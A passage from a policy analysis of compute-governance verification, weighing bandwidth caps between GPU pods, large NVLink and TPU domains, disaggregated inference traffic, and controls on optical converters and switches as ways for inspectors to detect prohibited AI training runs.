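- Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

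Better training methods narrow the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Training would then need 13.1 MB/s, only about 150 times as much as inference. A limit of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, would still slow such a run about a hundredfold. But loading Llama into a pod at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

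Pipeline parallelism would not easily get around the limit. In one of the paper's examples, a developer splits a very deep model across 128 pods, and each pod sends 5,000 two-byte numbers per token to the next. At 125 KB/s, the pipeline could process 12.5 tokens per second, or about 100 million in 90 days, compared with the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama.

All of this assumes that one pod is too small for a forbidden run. A pod of 128 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, half of MIRI's banned level. A pod of 1,152 could complete a much larger run without sending gradients outside the pod, so a monitor on its external links would detect almost nothing. Monitoring the scale-out network cards in every server would miss this traffic too, because NVLink traffic does not pass through them.

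Inference traffic has changed too. Companies now often process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another. The first group has to send the keys and values that attention needs, which for Llama come to about 516 KB per token:

126 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (keys and values) × 2 bytes

A pod running inference at 40,000 tokens per second would send about 21 GB/s. Ordinary training needs only six times as much bandwidth, and training methods designed to communicate less need far less than this kind of inference.

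A larger domain could hold both stages of inference, so that only text would cross its boundary. But a domain that size would also give the operator enough connected chips to train a model inside it. The traffic test works best with small pods and older ways of serving models, and the industry is moving away from both.

Inspectors would need other evidence. MIRI's draft would let them measure power and heat, install cameras, and rerun samples of the declared work, as well as restrict bandwidth. Rerunning samples would show what the chips had computed, whatever the size of the domain.

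### Are large domains easier to find and inspect?

Large sites are hard to hide, but a single domain is a small part of a site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A domain of 9,600 B200s would be equivalent to about 21,800 H100s and fairly easy to find. A domain of 1,152 B200s would be equivalent to about 2,600 H100s and might be harder to find. In NVL72 racks, the smaller domain would draw about three megawatts, including overheads.

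Larger domains more clearly help inspectors once they are on site, because there are fewer separate units to count and track. A cluster of 18,432 GPUs has 2,304 boundaries to check if it consists of eight-GPU servers, 256 if it consists of NVL72 racks, and 16 if each domain has 1,152 GPUs. However, each boundary of a larger domain has more links.

A large domain also needs software that tracks which chips are present and how they connect. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing management software gives operators detailed information about a cluster's layout. This software could help a cooperative company show what it had built, but they doubt regulators could rely on it if an operator were willing to tamper with it.

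### Would limits on optical parts work?

Limiting optical parts seems a poor substitute for tracking chips, because it is hard to judge a domain's size from the number of parts. The table compares the number of converters needed per accelerator in some of the designs described earlier.

| Design | Network counted | Optical converters per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 pod, 4,096 chips | Scale-up | 1.5 |
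| Blackwell NVL576, a quarter of full bandwidth between racks | Scale-up | 4.5 |
| Typical GB300 cluster with copper NVL72 racks | Scale-out | About 6 |
| Atlas 960E, if built with pluggable transceivers | Scale-up | About 12 |
| Blackwell NVL576, full bandwidth between racks | Scale-up | 18 |

A cap of four converters per accelerator would block an NVL576 with a quarter of the full bandwidth. It would also block ordinary clusters whose domains have only 72 GPUs, yet allow a torus of several thousand chips. Faster converters would weaken the cap further, since fewer of them could carry the same data.

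Pluggable transceivers would be especially hard to control. Ordinary data centres use the same modules, and Chinese companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers. A US export limit would do little to stop Huawei, which already has its own near-packaged optics. An agreement that included China could cover these suppliers, but it would still have to distinguish AI uses from many others. O'Gara and colleagues raise a similar concern that any restriction on network equipment could affect users who do not train AI.

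Co-packaged optics would be easier to track, because few companies can make them and each optical converter is attached to a particular switch or accelerator. But builders could instead use pluggable or near-packaged parts, which use more power. When the converter is attached to an accelerator, a regulator who tracks the accelerator is already tracking the optics.

Regulating switches is a better way to limit domains like NVIDIA's. A Blackwell NVL576 with full bandwidth between its racks needs 432 NVLink switch chips, and NVIDIA designs all of them. A limit on those chips would apply to both copper and optical domains. It would not apply to Google's toruses, which have no packet switches, though a regulator could count the 48 optical circuit switches in a TPU v4 pod.

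MIRI's draft allows for such controls but doesn't depend on them. Its definition of AI hardware includes networking equipment, but Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring production with memory, processor chips and their assembly. Every large domain needs those parts, whether its links are copper or optical.
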